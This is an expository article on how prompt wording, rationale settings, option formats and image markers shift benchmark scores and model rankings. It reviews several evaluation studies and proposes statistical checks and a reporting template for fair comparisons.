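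The count of two models that beat the backbone depends on small margins. ThinkLite is ahead by 0.06 points, and a single answer on SAT-Real, which has 150 questions, changes the 13-benchmark average by 0.05. Three more models are less than 0.2 points behind the backbone, so the count could almost as easily have been one or five. Vision-G1 beats the backbone whichever prompting rule is used, and R1-Onevision and Vision-R1 always score below it.

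Even the count of six comes from models that were prompted differently. All of them wrote rationales, but each reasoning model got the wording its makers had trained it on, while the backbone got a simple, general request. When Kancheti and colleagues tried the simple request on GThinker, its average fell to 59.57%, just below the backbone's, which would bring the count down to five. Vision-G1's average fell to 62.06% but stayed above the backbone's.

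### Does a common prompt equalise effort?

The first argument for a common prompt is that it stops evaluators from favouring one model during the test by putting more effort into its prompt. If an engineer spends a week on one model's prompt and an hour on another's, the difference between the models' scores partly reflects the engineer's work.

But whoever writes the common prompt has usually tried it on some model first. In *TP-Eval*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) tuned the wording of each task's prompt separately for three small models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, DeepSeek-VL-7B and a 4-billion-parameter version of InternVL, and then swapped the prompts between models. The prompts tuned for InternVL lowered the scores of both other models. If an evaluator developed a benchmark's prompt on InternVL, the comparison would favour InternVL even though every model received the same prompt.

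An evaluator can reduce this problem by fixing the prompt before seeing any results, or by using the prompt supplied by the benchmark's makers. Neither step corrects for tuning that developers did earlier. A developer who trained a model on thousands of questions in the benchmark's format has already tuned it to that format by changing its parameters instead of the prompt.

### Is a common prompt easier to reproduce?

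The second argument for using one prompt is that other teams can repeat the test more easily. They do avoid having to repeat a search for each model's best prompt. But the final test is hardly easier to repeat, because a table with one prompt per model is almost as easy to publish as a single prompt.

Giving every model the same prompt can even make published results disagree. In *VideoKR*, a June paper on training models to reason about expert-level videos, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) noticed that different papers gave substantially different scores for the same base models. After follow-up experiments, they attributed this mainly to prompts that did not match how a model was meant to work. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct is not a reasoning model, but some papers gave it elaborate instructions that others had designed for models trained to reflect on their own reasoning.

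A paper that does this may well be using one prompt for every model in its table, which makes its results consistent with each other but not with those in other papers. The mismatch also favors new work, because a weak score for the base model makes any further training look more effective. In Kancheti and colleagues' results, asking the backbone for a rationale lowered its score by 3.0 points, enough to increase the reasoning models' wins from one to six.

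Publishing the exact prompts does more for reproducibility than giving every model the same prompt. Without the published prompts, a reader who finds two different scores for one model can't tell whether the model version, the prompt wording or the scoring caused the difference.

### Does it prevent selective tuning?

The third argument concerns developers who tune the prompt for their own model and leave competing models with default prompts. In *One prompt is not enough* (May 2026), Kostiuk and Enevoldsen simulated this with six models that turn a text into a list of numbers, for uses such as search. Some leaderboards for these models let contributors set their own instructions. The researchers ran each model on 11 datasets, with about 40 plausible instructions for each dataset.

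With the default instructions, bge-large ranked fifth. It rose to third when it got its best instruction for each dataset and the other models kept their defaults. In a more extreme version, one party set every prompt, giving its favourite model the best instructions and all the others their worst. Any of the six models could then come first, including bge-small, which normally came last. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen describe this case as an upper bound. It could happen in a selective write-up by a single team, but it does not represent an open leaderboard.

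They compare the practice to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until something looks significant. A developer can do this without bad intentions, by trying several prompts while building a model and reporting the score from the one that worked best. For most of the models tested, published scores tended to be above the median score across plausible instructions.

The six models are small and don't generate replies, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to multimodal models. Both scenarios also favour one model over the rest, whereas defenders of tuned prompts want every model to get its best prompt. The simulation is strong evidence against letting only one side tune its prompt, but either a common prompt or tuning for every model would prevent that.

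### A common rule chosen by one side

Google's first Gemini models show how much can depend on the choice of a common rule. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) compared Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, the text-only exam. When each model gave one greedy answer, taking the most probable token at every step and writing no rationale, GPT-4 led 84.2% to 84.0%.

Google's headline result used a voting rule instead. The model wrote 32 rationales for each question, and if enough of them agreed on an answer, that answer counted. Otherwise the program used the greedy answer without a rationale. The team chose the agreement threshold on validation questions. With this rule, Gemini Ultra led 90.0% to 87.3%.

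Both comparisons treated the two models alike but gave opposite rankings. Voting added 6.0 points to Gemini Ultra's score and 3.1 to GPT-4's. The Gemini Team reported that its model was most accurate with this voting rule, and the claim that Gemini Ultra was the first to exceed the human-expert score of 89.8% depended on it. With five solved examples and no voting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 86.4%. The main results table included this comparison too, so an attentive reader could see that the ranking was not settled.

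The same paper has an image example with unequal settings. On MMMU, the Gemini Team reported that Gemini Ultra beat the previous best result, from GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images), by more than 5 points. Gemini Ultra scored 62.4% by majority vote over 32 replies, while GPT-4V scored 56.8% with one reply. With one reply each, the lead was 2.6 points. The claim that Gemini Ultra did better in five of the six disciplines also depended on the vote, because GPT-4V was ahead in business as well as science when each model gave one reply.

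These models are long outdated, but the case shows that developers still have a choice to make when every model is tested in the same setting. They can't pick a separate prompt for each model, but they can pick the setting, and a developer who has tried several will be tempted to publish the one that puts its own model first.

### When the same words are not the same treatment

The argument against giving every model the same prompt is that a wording may suit one model's training but work badly for another model. Xie and colleagues give an example from a task about safety helmets. With the original prompt, "Is the person in the picture wearing a helmet?", LLaVA got 65% right and DeepSeek 79%. With a longer instruction to evaluate whether the person was wearing adequate headgear, LLaVA rose to 88% and DeepSeek fell to 61%. When the researchers rephrased the longer version as a question, using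 almost the same words, LLaVA scored 69% and DeepSeek 83%.

DeepSeek therefore led by 14 points with the first prompt, trailed by 27 with the second and led by 14 with the third. Nobody could have predicted this by reading the prompts, and the wording that helped LLaVA most is ungrammatical. Giving every model any one of these three prompts would have produced a clear winner, but the choice of prompt would have been arbitrary.

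If a score is meant to reflect ordinary use, a good model should cope with any clear question, and a failure caused by the wording is a real weakness. GThinker did much worse when asked plainly, scoring 8 points below R1-Onevision, a model it beat by almost 16 when both wrote rationales. That would certainly matter in a chat product, where people type whatever they like. But if the score is meant to measure what a model can do, the plain prompt gives too low a result, since GThinker evidently could answer most of those questions.

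A second reply is that such swings cancel out over many tasks. Xie and colleagues' own totals mostly support this. The table shows average accuracy over 83 visual tasks from MMT-Bench, a broad benchmark.

| Model | Original prompts | Prompts tuned for the model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 55.2% | 57.3% |
| Mini-InternVL-4B | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.4% |

Tuning helped LLaVA most and cut its gap with DeepSeek from 4.8 points to 2.9, but the order of the three models stayed the same. Only some kinds of task gained much. Simple recognition hardly improved, presumably because the models already understood what to do, and difficult tasks such as image retrieval hardly improved either. On one task about similarities between two pictures, LLaVA had answered "Yes" to all 180 questions, and a slight rewording nearly doubled its accuracy. The wording therefore matters much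 more to a user who cares about one task than to one who reads only the total.

### The HELM study

A larger experiment on text models, from November 2025, helps separate the effect of the wording from that of the setting. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) started from HELM, a public framework that usually tests every model with one fixed prompt. They ran six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. Two asked for an answer without a rationale, and a third asked for a rationale. The other two used optimisers, programs that searched for good solved examples and, in one case, good instructions as well.

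When each model got its best-scoring method, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows three of the reversals and the overall average for the two leading models. The rationale-prompt column is important because all six models received the same prompt.

| Benchmark | Models | HELM's direct prompt | Common rationale prompt | Best method for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 76.3 / 77.1 | 79.7 / 76.2 | 80.6 / 78.4 |
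| GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPT-4o / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 / 84.0 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 21.0 / 34.0 | 35.3 / 34.2 | 35.3 / 34.7 |
| Average of all seven | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 64.8 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 72.7 | 69.8 / 73.2 |

All three reversals appeared with the common rationale prompt, without tuning for each model. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the rationale prompt raised accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the optimisers added only another 0.1 points. The optimisers did reorder some models further down the rankings, moving the small model Qwen3 4B from fourth place to second on GSM8K.

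MedCalc-Bench shows why the direct prompt was a poor choice. All six models received the same prompt, but only OpenAI's o3-mini, the one reasoning model among them, was free to reason before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers ran without its reasoning mode, had to answer almost immediately. The 13-point gap between the two disappeared when Claude could write out its working. An evaluator who wants to treat reasoning models and other models equally should give all of them room to reason, or none of them.

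Many of the ranking reversals are smaller than the margins of error, which are around 2 to 5 points on most of the benchmarks. The optimisers never saw the test questions, but picking the best of five methods by its test score still favours lucky results. Aali and colleagues are right that the prompt can change the leaderboard for a single benchmark, but the six models finished in the same order under all five methods when ranked by average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

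### Four rules in use

Image and video benchmarks differ on whether to give every model the same prompt or each its best. The table compares four rules, including the one Fu and colleagues adopted for video and the one used for the *MMMU Pro* leaderboard (2026). Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran that leaderboard until the benchmark became too easy for new models.

| Evaluation | Which prompt a model gets | What is equal | Main weakness |
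|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Its makers' default, or else the wording that did best on validation questions | The intention to find a suitable prompt | Only some models get a search |
| MMMU-Pro | A direct prompt and a rationale prompt, with the higher score reported | The two prompts tried | The score doesn't reveal which prompt won |
| Vals AI | One rationale prompt | The wording and the temperature | A model that can't follow it gets no alternative |
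| *VideoKR* | The official prompt, or else a toolkit's default | Respect for the makers' advice | Makers may have tuned their advice to the test |

Under the MMMU rule, Yue and colleagues tuned prompts only for models that had no official one, using the best wording they could find on about 900 validation questions. A model with an official prompt kept it, even if it was mediocre. Results on the validation questions therefore slightly favour models with tuned prompts. The separate test set of 10,500 questions avoids that problem.

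MMMU-Pro treats the models more evenly, since it tests each with the same two prompts and takes the higher score. This introduces some luck. If both prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the higher score would exceed the true accuracy by σ/√π on average, where σ is the standard error of one score. For 1,730 questions and a model near 50%, that is about 0.7 points, and less in practice because both prompts use the same questions. This bias is small compared with the error that taking the higher score prevents. In the ten-option format, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 55.0%, using the rationale prompt. If Yue and colleagues had used its direct score of 42.7% and kept the higher score for every other model, it would have come fifth.

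Vals AI gave every model the rationale prompt from MMMU-Pro at a temperature of zero, using the version of the benchmark with about four options per question. It still had to make exceptions, giving reasoning models a limit of 16,384 output tokens instead of 8,192 and adapting its answer extraction to replies with formatting marks. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.64%, and the top 12 models were within 2.7 points of each other.

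Qwen 3.5 Plus came last of 93 models with 22.77%, below the 24.9% expected from random guessing, while the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.91%. Vals AI gives no cause, but a fault in running the test or extracting the answers is much more likely than a lack of ability. Giving every model the same prompt doesn't prevent such results. Leaderboards should decide in advance how to handle scores that look impossible, for instance by having someone read the replies and repeat the test with the makers' prompt.

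Fu and colleagues rely most on the model makers' own choices. They use the official prompt where there is one and otherwise the default in LMMs-Eval, an open testing toolkit. They also follow the makers' recommended settings for video frames, run each model three times and report the mean. The number of frames can matter more than the wording of the prompt. On general video questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 59.1% with 16 frames and 64.1% with 128. When frame counts were matched, none of the reasoning models trained from it beat it by more than 1.5 points on those questions. Researchers who gave their new model 128 frames and the backbone 16 could therefore report a large improvement that didn't come from training.

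With official prompts, the benefits of reasoning training looked modest. Three rival reasoning models in the Qwen3-VL-8B group scored 0.4 to 0.7 points below the base model on general video questions and 0.7 to 1.5 points above it on questions that need expert knowledge. Fu and colleagues' own model also lost 0.5 points on the general questions, but it gained 3.0 on the expert ones. Because Fu and colleagues chose the prompt for their own model, they had an opportunity for the selective tuning that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen warn about, and a rule based on official prompts can't remove that opportunity.

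### An equal tuning budget

One compromise is to tune a prompt for every model but give each the same budget. The evaluator fixes the number of candidate prompts, the development questions and the limit on reply length. For each model *m*, the chosen prompt is

*p*\*(*m*) = the *p* in *P*(*m*) with the highest *A*_dev(*m*, *p*),

where *P*(*m*) is the set of candidates tried for that model and *A*_dev is accuracy on the development questions. The reported score is *A*_test(*m*, *p*\*(*m*)), from questions that played no part in the choice.

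Xie and colleagues automated a search of this kind. GPT-4o mini proposed three new wordings per round for 16 rounds. It saw how earlier wordings had scored and an explanation of the model's mistakes. To stop the wording from drifting away from the original question, each candidate's score combined accuracy *a* with similarity to the original prompt *s*:

*c* = α × *a* + (1 − α) × *s*.

In the final selection, α values between 0.5 and 0.6 produced the prompts that did best on the test. At 0.8, the search gave too much weight to accuracy on the examples, and the chosen prompts did worse on new questions.

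Each task had only about 20 examples, so each example counted for about 5 points of accuracy, and the best of 48 wordings was bound to be partly lucky. Tuning improved LLaVA on 32 tasks and made it roughly 6% worse on six. Aali and colleagues had a similar failure on MMLU-Pro, where they had only 35 questions for building prompts and 35 for choosing among them. Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with a prompt found by one of their optimisers, compared with 64.7% with HELM's standard prompt. Giving every model the same tuning budget can therefore leave a model worse off than no tuning if the budget is too small.

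Even with equal budgets, the candidates may suit some models better than others if GPT-4o mini writes them all. A model trained on an unusual template, as GThinker was, might never get a candidate close to that template. An easy remedy is to add each maker's recommended prompt to the candidates. The evaluator can still reject that prompt if it does badly on the development questions.

Someone should also read the winning prompts to check that they explain the task without supplying part of the answer. When Xie and colleagues left out the explanations of mistakes, one search produced a prompt stating that option A meant normal behaviour and option B abnormal. It scored well, but they considered the result misleading because it came from a guess about the order of the options, not from a clearer question.

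The other objection is that searching for each model's best prompt takes too many replies. Trying 48 wordings on 20 questions for each of 83 tasks takes almost 80,000 replies per model, about five times as many as the test itself. In the HELM results, nearly all the average gain came from the rationale, so an evaluator could instead try just a direct prompt, a general rationale prompt and the makers' prompt on 200 development questions, for 600 replies per model. This would catch the large failures, such as GThinker's, but miss the point or so that a longer search might add.

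### Reporting both scores

The other compromise is to publish two scores for each model, one with a common prompt and one with a tuned prompt. Readers can then see whether the choice of prompt changes the ranking, which it does not in Xie and colleagues' totals. The difference between a model's two scores also shows how much performance a buyer would lose by not tuning the prompt.

Reporting two scores, however, lets developers choose which to advertise. The Gemini Team published both comparisons with GPT-4, but most people remember the 90% score. Evaluators should therefore state which score is the main one before running the test. It should be the common-prompt score if readers will type their own questions, and the tuned score if they will write one prompt and reuse it.

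Papers that claim an improvement from training should report at least two scores per model. Four runs are enough, with the backbone and the new model each tested on a plain prompt and a rationale prompt. If the new model scores higher only when the backbone also has to write a rationale, the paper can still claim that training improved the model's rationales, but not that it made the model better at the task, because users could get the same accuracy from the backbone by not asking for reasoning.

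## Checking whether a ranking survives other prompts

An evaluator can check whether a ranking depends on the prompt by repeating the comparison under several prompts. This takes a few extra runs, and the analysis requires only the stored result for each question.

### Planning the runs

The evaluator should choose the settings and wordings before seeing any scores. For an image benchmark, the evaluator could use two settings, a direct answer and a rationale, with three wordings of each: the benchmark's own, a shorter one and a more formal one. With five models and 1,730 questions, these six prompts require 51,900 replies. A random sample of 600 questions would cut this to 18,000 but make the margins of error about 1.7 times as wide.

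Each wording should be one that a sensible evaluator might have used. A prompt that contains a hint to the answer or calls for a careless reply doesn't test whether the ranking survives a reasonable change in wording.

Every model then answers every question under every prompt, and the evaluator records each reply as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Recording only total scores would again hide gains and losses that cancel out. When Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted images slightly in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, a small Qwen3-VL model's answers went from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times.

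### Which shifts can change the order

Suppose that models *a* and *b* both answer under prompts *p* and *p*′. The shift for model *m* is

Δ(*m*) = *A*(*m*, *p*′) − *A*(*m*, *p*),

where *A* is accuracy. The lead of *a* over *b* under the first prompt is

*L*(*p*) = *A*(*a*, *p*) − *A*(*b*, *p*).

Subtracting one model's shift from the other's gives the difference of differences,

*D* = Δ(*a*) − Δ(*b*), and so *L*(*p*′) = *L*(*p*) + *D*.

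If the new prompt moves both models equally, *D* is zero and the lead stays the same, however large the shift. For example, models at 70% and 68% that both lose 10 points end at 60% and 58%. If the second model loses only 7 points, *D* is −3 and the second model leads by 1 point. The order reverses only when *D* has the opposite sign to the original lead and is larger in magnitude.

To find the uncertainty in *D*, the evaluator works it out for each question *i*:

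*d*_i = [*x*_i(*a*, *p*′) − *x*_i(*a*, *p*)] − [*x*_i(*b*, *p*′) − *x*_i(*b*, *p*)],

where *x* is the stored 1 or 0. *D* is the average of these values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*n* for *n* questions. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error. The same method works for a lead under one prompt, with *x*_i(*a*, *p*) − *x*_i(*b*, *p*) in place of *d*_i.

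The evaluator can then sort each pair of models:

- If one model leads under every prompt, and by more than the margin of error under most of them, the order survives.
- If each model has a lead beyond the margin of error under at least one prompt, the pair has a real rank reversal, and the report should name the prompts.
- Any other pair is best reported as a tie.

Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, about two leads could exceed a 95% margin by chance under any one prompt. A stricter margin is sensible for a long leaderboard. These margins also account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Six prompts are a small sample of those people might use, and a seventh could still change the order.

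### Sixty-one prompts

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) ran the widest test of this kind on multimodal models. They wrote 61 zero-shot prompts in 15 categories, including option layout, bad grammar, personas, threats of penalties and step-by-step reasoning. They tested eight open models and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on up to three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMStar (1,500 questions that need their images), the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, and MVBench (4,000 questions about videos). The proprietary models answered only 100 of the video questions, so their MVBench scores have margins of error of about 10 points.

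Ismithdeen and colleagues report accuracy swings of up to 15% for certain prompts and models. On MMMU-Pro, for example, GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the baseline prompt and 68.0% with the best one. Some drops were much larger, such as Gemini's fall from 58.3% to 18.3% when told to act as a careless student, but that prompt is designed to produce mistakes, so it shouldn't be used in a stability check.

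The researchers report a trimmed mean alongside each baseline score. This is the average of a model's scores after dropping the highest and lowest 10%. The table shows both figures for three of the models on MMMU-Pro, along with their scores for three ways of asking for the answer.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: answer directly with the option letter | 53.5% | 58.3% | 59.3% |
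| Respond only with the letter | 52.7% | 55.7% | 59.5% |
| Answer in the form "Answer:" and a letter | 61.3% | 57.9% | 58.6% |
| Put "Answer:" and a letter on the last line | 66.2% | 65.8% | 57.7% |
| Trimmed mean over all prompts | 57.8% | 57.0% | 57.9% |

GPT-4o trails Gemini by 4.8 points on the baseline prompt but leads by 0.8 on the trimmed mean. GPT-4o scored higher on nearly two thirds of the 59 prompts used on this benchmark (the other two were for video). An evaluator who used only the baseline prompt would have ranked Gemini higher, which was the less common result.

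The contrast is starker with InternVL2.5-38B, an open model, which beat GPT-4o by 5.8 points on the baseline prompt but lost by 8.5 when the prompt specified only the reply's last line. From the first prompt to the second, GPT-4o gained 12.7 points and InternVL lost 1.6, so *D* is 14.3 points. The last-line prompt doesn't ask for reasoning but leaves room for it, and GPT-4o did about as well with this prompt as when asked to think step by step. The largest swings in the study therefore come mostly from leaving room for a rationale instead of requiring a direct answer, rather than from small changes in phrasing.

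### What 1,730 questions can show

For a model with true accuracy *p*, the standard error of a score on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 55% accuracy on MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, this is about 1.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.3. If the errors in two models' scores were independent, the standard error of one model's lead over the other would be 1.2 × √2, or 1.7 points, and the margin 3.3. The true margin is usually somewhat smaller because both models answer the same questions.

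Gemini's baseline lead of 4.8 points is larger than this margin, so it is probably real for that prompt. GPT-4o's 0.8-point lead on the trimmed mean is far too small to show that GPT-4o is better on average. Averaging over prompts doesn't help much, because every prompt uses the same questions and an unrepresentative sample would affect all the scores.

The evidence for a change in Gemini's lead is stronger. From the baseline to the trimmed mean, GPT-4o gained 4.3 points and Gemini lost 1.3, so the lead changed by *D* = 5.6 points. Even with four independent errors of 1.2 points, the standard error of *D* would be 2.4 and the margin of error about 4.7, which is smaller than *D*. The data support the claim that Gemini's lead depends on the prompt, but not the claim that GPT-4o overtakes it.

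The trimmed mean is also biased. With 59 prompts, it removes extremes by dropping the six highest and six lowest scores. For both GPT-4o and Gemini, the six highest include all four step-by-step prompts and the last-line prompt, so trimming removes the prompts that gave the most room for reasoning. A better summary would average the wordings within each setting and report the direct and rationale averages separately.

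### "Chain-of-thought" prompts that allow only a letter

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps proprietary models but not open ones. Their appendix gives a reason to doubt the conclusion about open models. It lists four chain-of-thought prompts, each with two possible endings. One ending instructs the model to respond only with the letter of the best choice, and the other instructs it to put the letter on the last line. The first ending forbids the model to write any reasoning, even in the prompt that also instructs it to outline two lines of reasoning and justify its choice.

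The open models appear to have received the letter-only ending. The small model MiniCPM-V 2.6 sometimes replied to one of these prompts with the placeholder "$LETTER", which appears only in that ending. The proprietary models probably received the other ending, because their scores rose to about the level of the last-line prompt.

If so, the study never tested whether a written rationale helps the open models. The last-line prompt, which had the same wording for every model, comes closest to a fair test. It lowered the MMMU-Pro scores of all six open models by 0.8 to 4.1 points from the baseline. That agrees with the paper's conclusion, but the prompt does not ask for reasoning, and the models may have written none. Comparing reply lengths would help show whether they did.

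Evaluators can avoid this problem by reading every prompt in full before the runs, including the endings that software adds.

### Brackets, commas and letters

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, November 2025) tested 48 ways of laying out the same options, which differed only in details that seem to have no meaning. The layouts combined four sets of labels (such as A/B/C/D and 1/2/3/4), four kinds of punctuation after or around the label, and three ways of separating the options. Seven open models answered questions from five image benchmarks in every format, with the options rotated to cancel out any preference for a position.

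The rankings often changed. On A-OKVQA, a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge, LLaVA-OneVision moved from second-last to first between two formats, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points. The order was steadier on MMBench and V\*Bench, a test of fine visual detail, where the leading model stayed first but lower-ranked models moved.

Part of the cause is how software divides text into tokens. It may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so that the letter A, which the model must give as its answer, never appears in the prompt as a separate token. When this happened, accuracy fell by an average of 43 points for LLaVA-1.5, 31 for LLaVA-OneVision and 18 for Qwen2-VL, but rose slightly for Qwen2.5-VL and by 4 points for Phi-4. Because the shift differs so much between models, it can reverse their rankings. MMMU and MMMU-Pro both use the "(A)" format.

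Scores varied less for newer and larger models, though not always. On V\*Bench, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% across the 48 formats, and GPT-5.2-nano between 57.2% and 61.4%. These ranges don't overlap, so mini led in every format, even though Rosenthal and colleagues count this much variation as substantial sensitivity. The two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL scored closer together, and the 7B model beat the 32B one in 7 of the 48 formats.

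Choosing a good format for each model on one benchmark avoided large losses in accuracy on another but otherwise made little difference. With formats chosen on the high-resolution benchmark HRBench-4K, three older models scored 41 to 65 points higher on A-OKVQA than with its standard format. The other four changed by less than 3 points. On V\*Bench, the same formats lowered average accuracy by about a point. An evaluator might therefore include two or three option formats in a stability check, mainly to catch a model that scores much lower with one of them.

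### Red circles and blue squares

The prompt also includes anything drawn on the image. Some benchmarks mark two points in a photograph and ask which is closer to the camera. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on questions like this, and on matching points in two images, using 16 marker styles. The markers varied in color, shape, size and label, while the questions and photographs stayed the same. Accuracy varied by up to 21%. Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers and lost to it with blue ones.

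They also showed how someone could exploit this. On the depth questions from BLINK, InternVL3-8B ranked fourth of nine with the default marker and eighth with a square one. With larger label text it ranked third, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the printed scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 85, so InternVL3-8B rose to third by getting one more question right while Gemini 2.5 Pro got one fewer. The fall to eighth is better evidence because it took a net loss of 11 correct answers.

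Feng and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to separate the effect of a marker from luck. It draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and compares the default marker with another on that draw. After many draws, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval, and the marker has a statistically significant effect if the interval excludes zero. Every model had at least one marker with a significant effect. But with about 15 alternatives per model, the odds of at least one false positive are roughly even by chance alone, so an evaluator should look at how many markers pass the test and by how much. The method also works for *D*, if each draw keeps all the models' results for a question together.

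The problem is worse for some benchmarks than others. The researchers saved the images at four levels of JPEG compression, which people can hardly tell apart. The order of several models changed on the BLINK depth questions, but only one pair swapped places on MME, a more conventional test of perception and knowledge. Scores on random samples of 100 questions also varied much more on the marker tasks than on MME. Benchmark makers can help by publishing clean images with the marker coordinates, so that others can redraw the markers and average the scores over several styles.

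### Spreading the prompts over the questions

Running every prompt on every question may take too much compute. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this in MERA Multi, a Russian benchmark with 18 tasks on images, audio and video. Each task has ten prompts, spread evenly over its questions, and a model answers each question once. A single run therefore gives a score that is roughly an average over the ten prompts. A later analysis found that some of the prompts shifted scores significantly, which supports using more than one.

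This design makes a score less dependent on any one wording, but it doesn't show whether a ranking survives a change of wording. If a task's 1,200 questions are split across ten prompts, each prompt gets only 120, so the standard error of a model's score under one prompt is about 4.5 points. Each prompt also gets different questions, so a low score could be due to bad wording or hard questions. Some of the ten prompts ask for reasoning and others don't, so the average can hide the fact that a model does well in only one of these settings.

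A good compromise is to divide the full benchmark's questions among the prompts, and to run every prompt on a random subset of a few hundred questions. Comparisons between models remain fair if every model gets the same wording for the same question.

### A ranking that stayed the same

Many comparisons survive a change of wording. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 models notice flawed questions, such as an anatomy question paired with a geometric diagram. To check stability, they rewrote the prompt in a formal and a concise style and ran three of the models on 300 questions. The combined score, from 0 to 100, covers how often a model notices the flaw, how well it explains the flaw and how useful its response is.

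| Model | Original wording | Formal | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.0 | 39.2 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.6 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.5 | 18.2 | 16.5 |

No score changed by more than 2.9 points, and the ranking stayed the same. But Gemini's lead over GPT-5-mini grew from 3.1 points with the original wording to 7.0 with the concise one. If this 3.9-point change (*D*) had favored GPT-5-mini instead, GPT-5-mini would have ranked above Gemini.

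The check was also easy to pass because the three models ranked first, fifth and ninth in the main results. Gemini 3 Pro's closest rival there was GPT-5.1, only 0.8 points behind, and a paired bootstrap could not distinguish the two. Li and colleagues found that this was true of four of the 13 neighboring pairs on the full list. The check would have been more informative if it had included the closest pairs.

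In this benchmark too, changing the setting affected results more than rewording the prompt. No rewording changed any model's detection rate by more than 2.7 points. In a separate test on 120 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out 39.3% of the flaws at low reasoning effort and 46.7% at high effort.

### The luck in the best of ten prompts

Reporting the higher of two scores, as MMMU-Pro does, biases the result slightly upward through chance, and the bias grows with the number of prompts tried. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 55% under each of ten prompts and the standard error of each score is 1.2 points. If the errors are independent, chance alone will put the highest of the ten scores about 1.54 standard errors, or 1.8 points, above the true accuracy on average, for an expected result of 56.8%.

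In practice, the errors are correlated because all ten prompts use the same questions. An unusually easy set raises every score, and picking the highest adds no further luck from that source. If the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, and σ is the standard error, then

expected excess ≈ 1.54 × σ × √(1 − *ρ*).

The correlation depends on how many answers change. If two prompts are equally accurate and a share *f* of the questions switches between right and wrong, then

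*ρ* = 1 − *f* / (2*p*(1 − *p*)).

At 55% accuracy, if 10% of results switch, the correlation is about 0.8 and the expected excess falls from 1.8 points to 0.8. If 25% switch, the correlation is about 0.5 and the expected excess falls from 1.8 points to 1.3.

These numbers are small on 1,730 questions but grow quickly on smaller benchmarks. With 300 questions and a correlation of 0.8, the expected excess is 2.0 points. If a developer reports the best of ten prompts for its own model but only one for a rival, its model would appear to lead by that much even if the two were equal.

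Comparing two models by their best scores can still favor one of them, even if both are tested with ten prompts. When a model's answers change more from prompt to prompt, its scores are less correlated across prompts, so its best score includes more luck. Choosing the prompt on separate development questions removes this bias, as does averaging over all ten prompts.

### A reporting template

The table lists what another team needs to repeat a comparison and judge the ranking. Its entries describe an invented comparison of Models X and Y on 1,730 multiple-choice questions with images.

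| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact version names and the dates of the runs |
| Prompts | Full text of six prompts, three direct and three with a rationale, chosen before the first run; options in the form "A." on separate lines |
| Solved examples | None (otherwise their number, source, order and whether they include rationales) |
| Reasoning effort | Thinking off for both models; no tools; one attempt; temperature 0 |
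| Images | Original files at full resolution, with no added compression |
| Token limit | 4,096 new tokens; 0.3% of rationales reached it |
| Readout | Letter after "Answer:" on the last line, with the same rule for both models |
| Parse failures | Direct: 0.2% for X and 0.1% for Y. Rationale: 1.2% for X and 0.9% for Y. All counted as wrong |
| Accuracy of X | Direct 64.9% ± 2.2; rationale 68.0% ± 2.2 |
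| Lead of X over Y | Direct +3.1 ± 2.4; rationale +0.9 ± 2.3 |
| Change in the lead (*D*) | −2.2 ± 3.0 |
| Main score, named in advance | Average over the three rationale prompts |

For tuned prompts, the report should also state the search effort, and for reasoning models the average number of reasoning tokens.

In this example, X is ahead when both models answer directly, and the two are tied when they write a rationale. X's lead may still be the same in both settings, because the margin for *D* includes zero. To find out whether the prompt changed the comparison, the evaluator would need more questions rather than more prompts.
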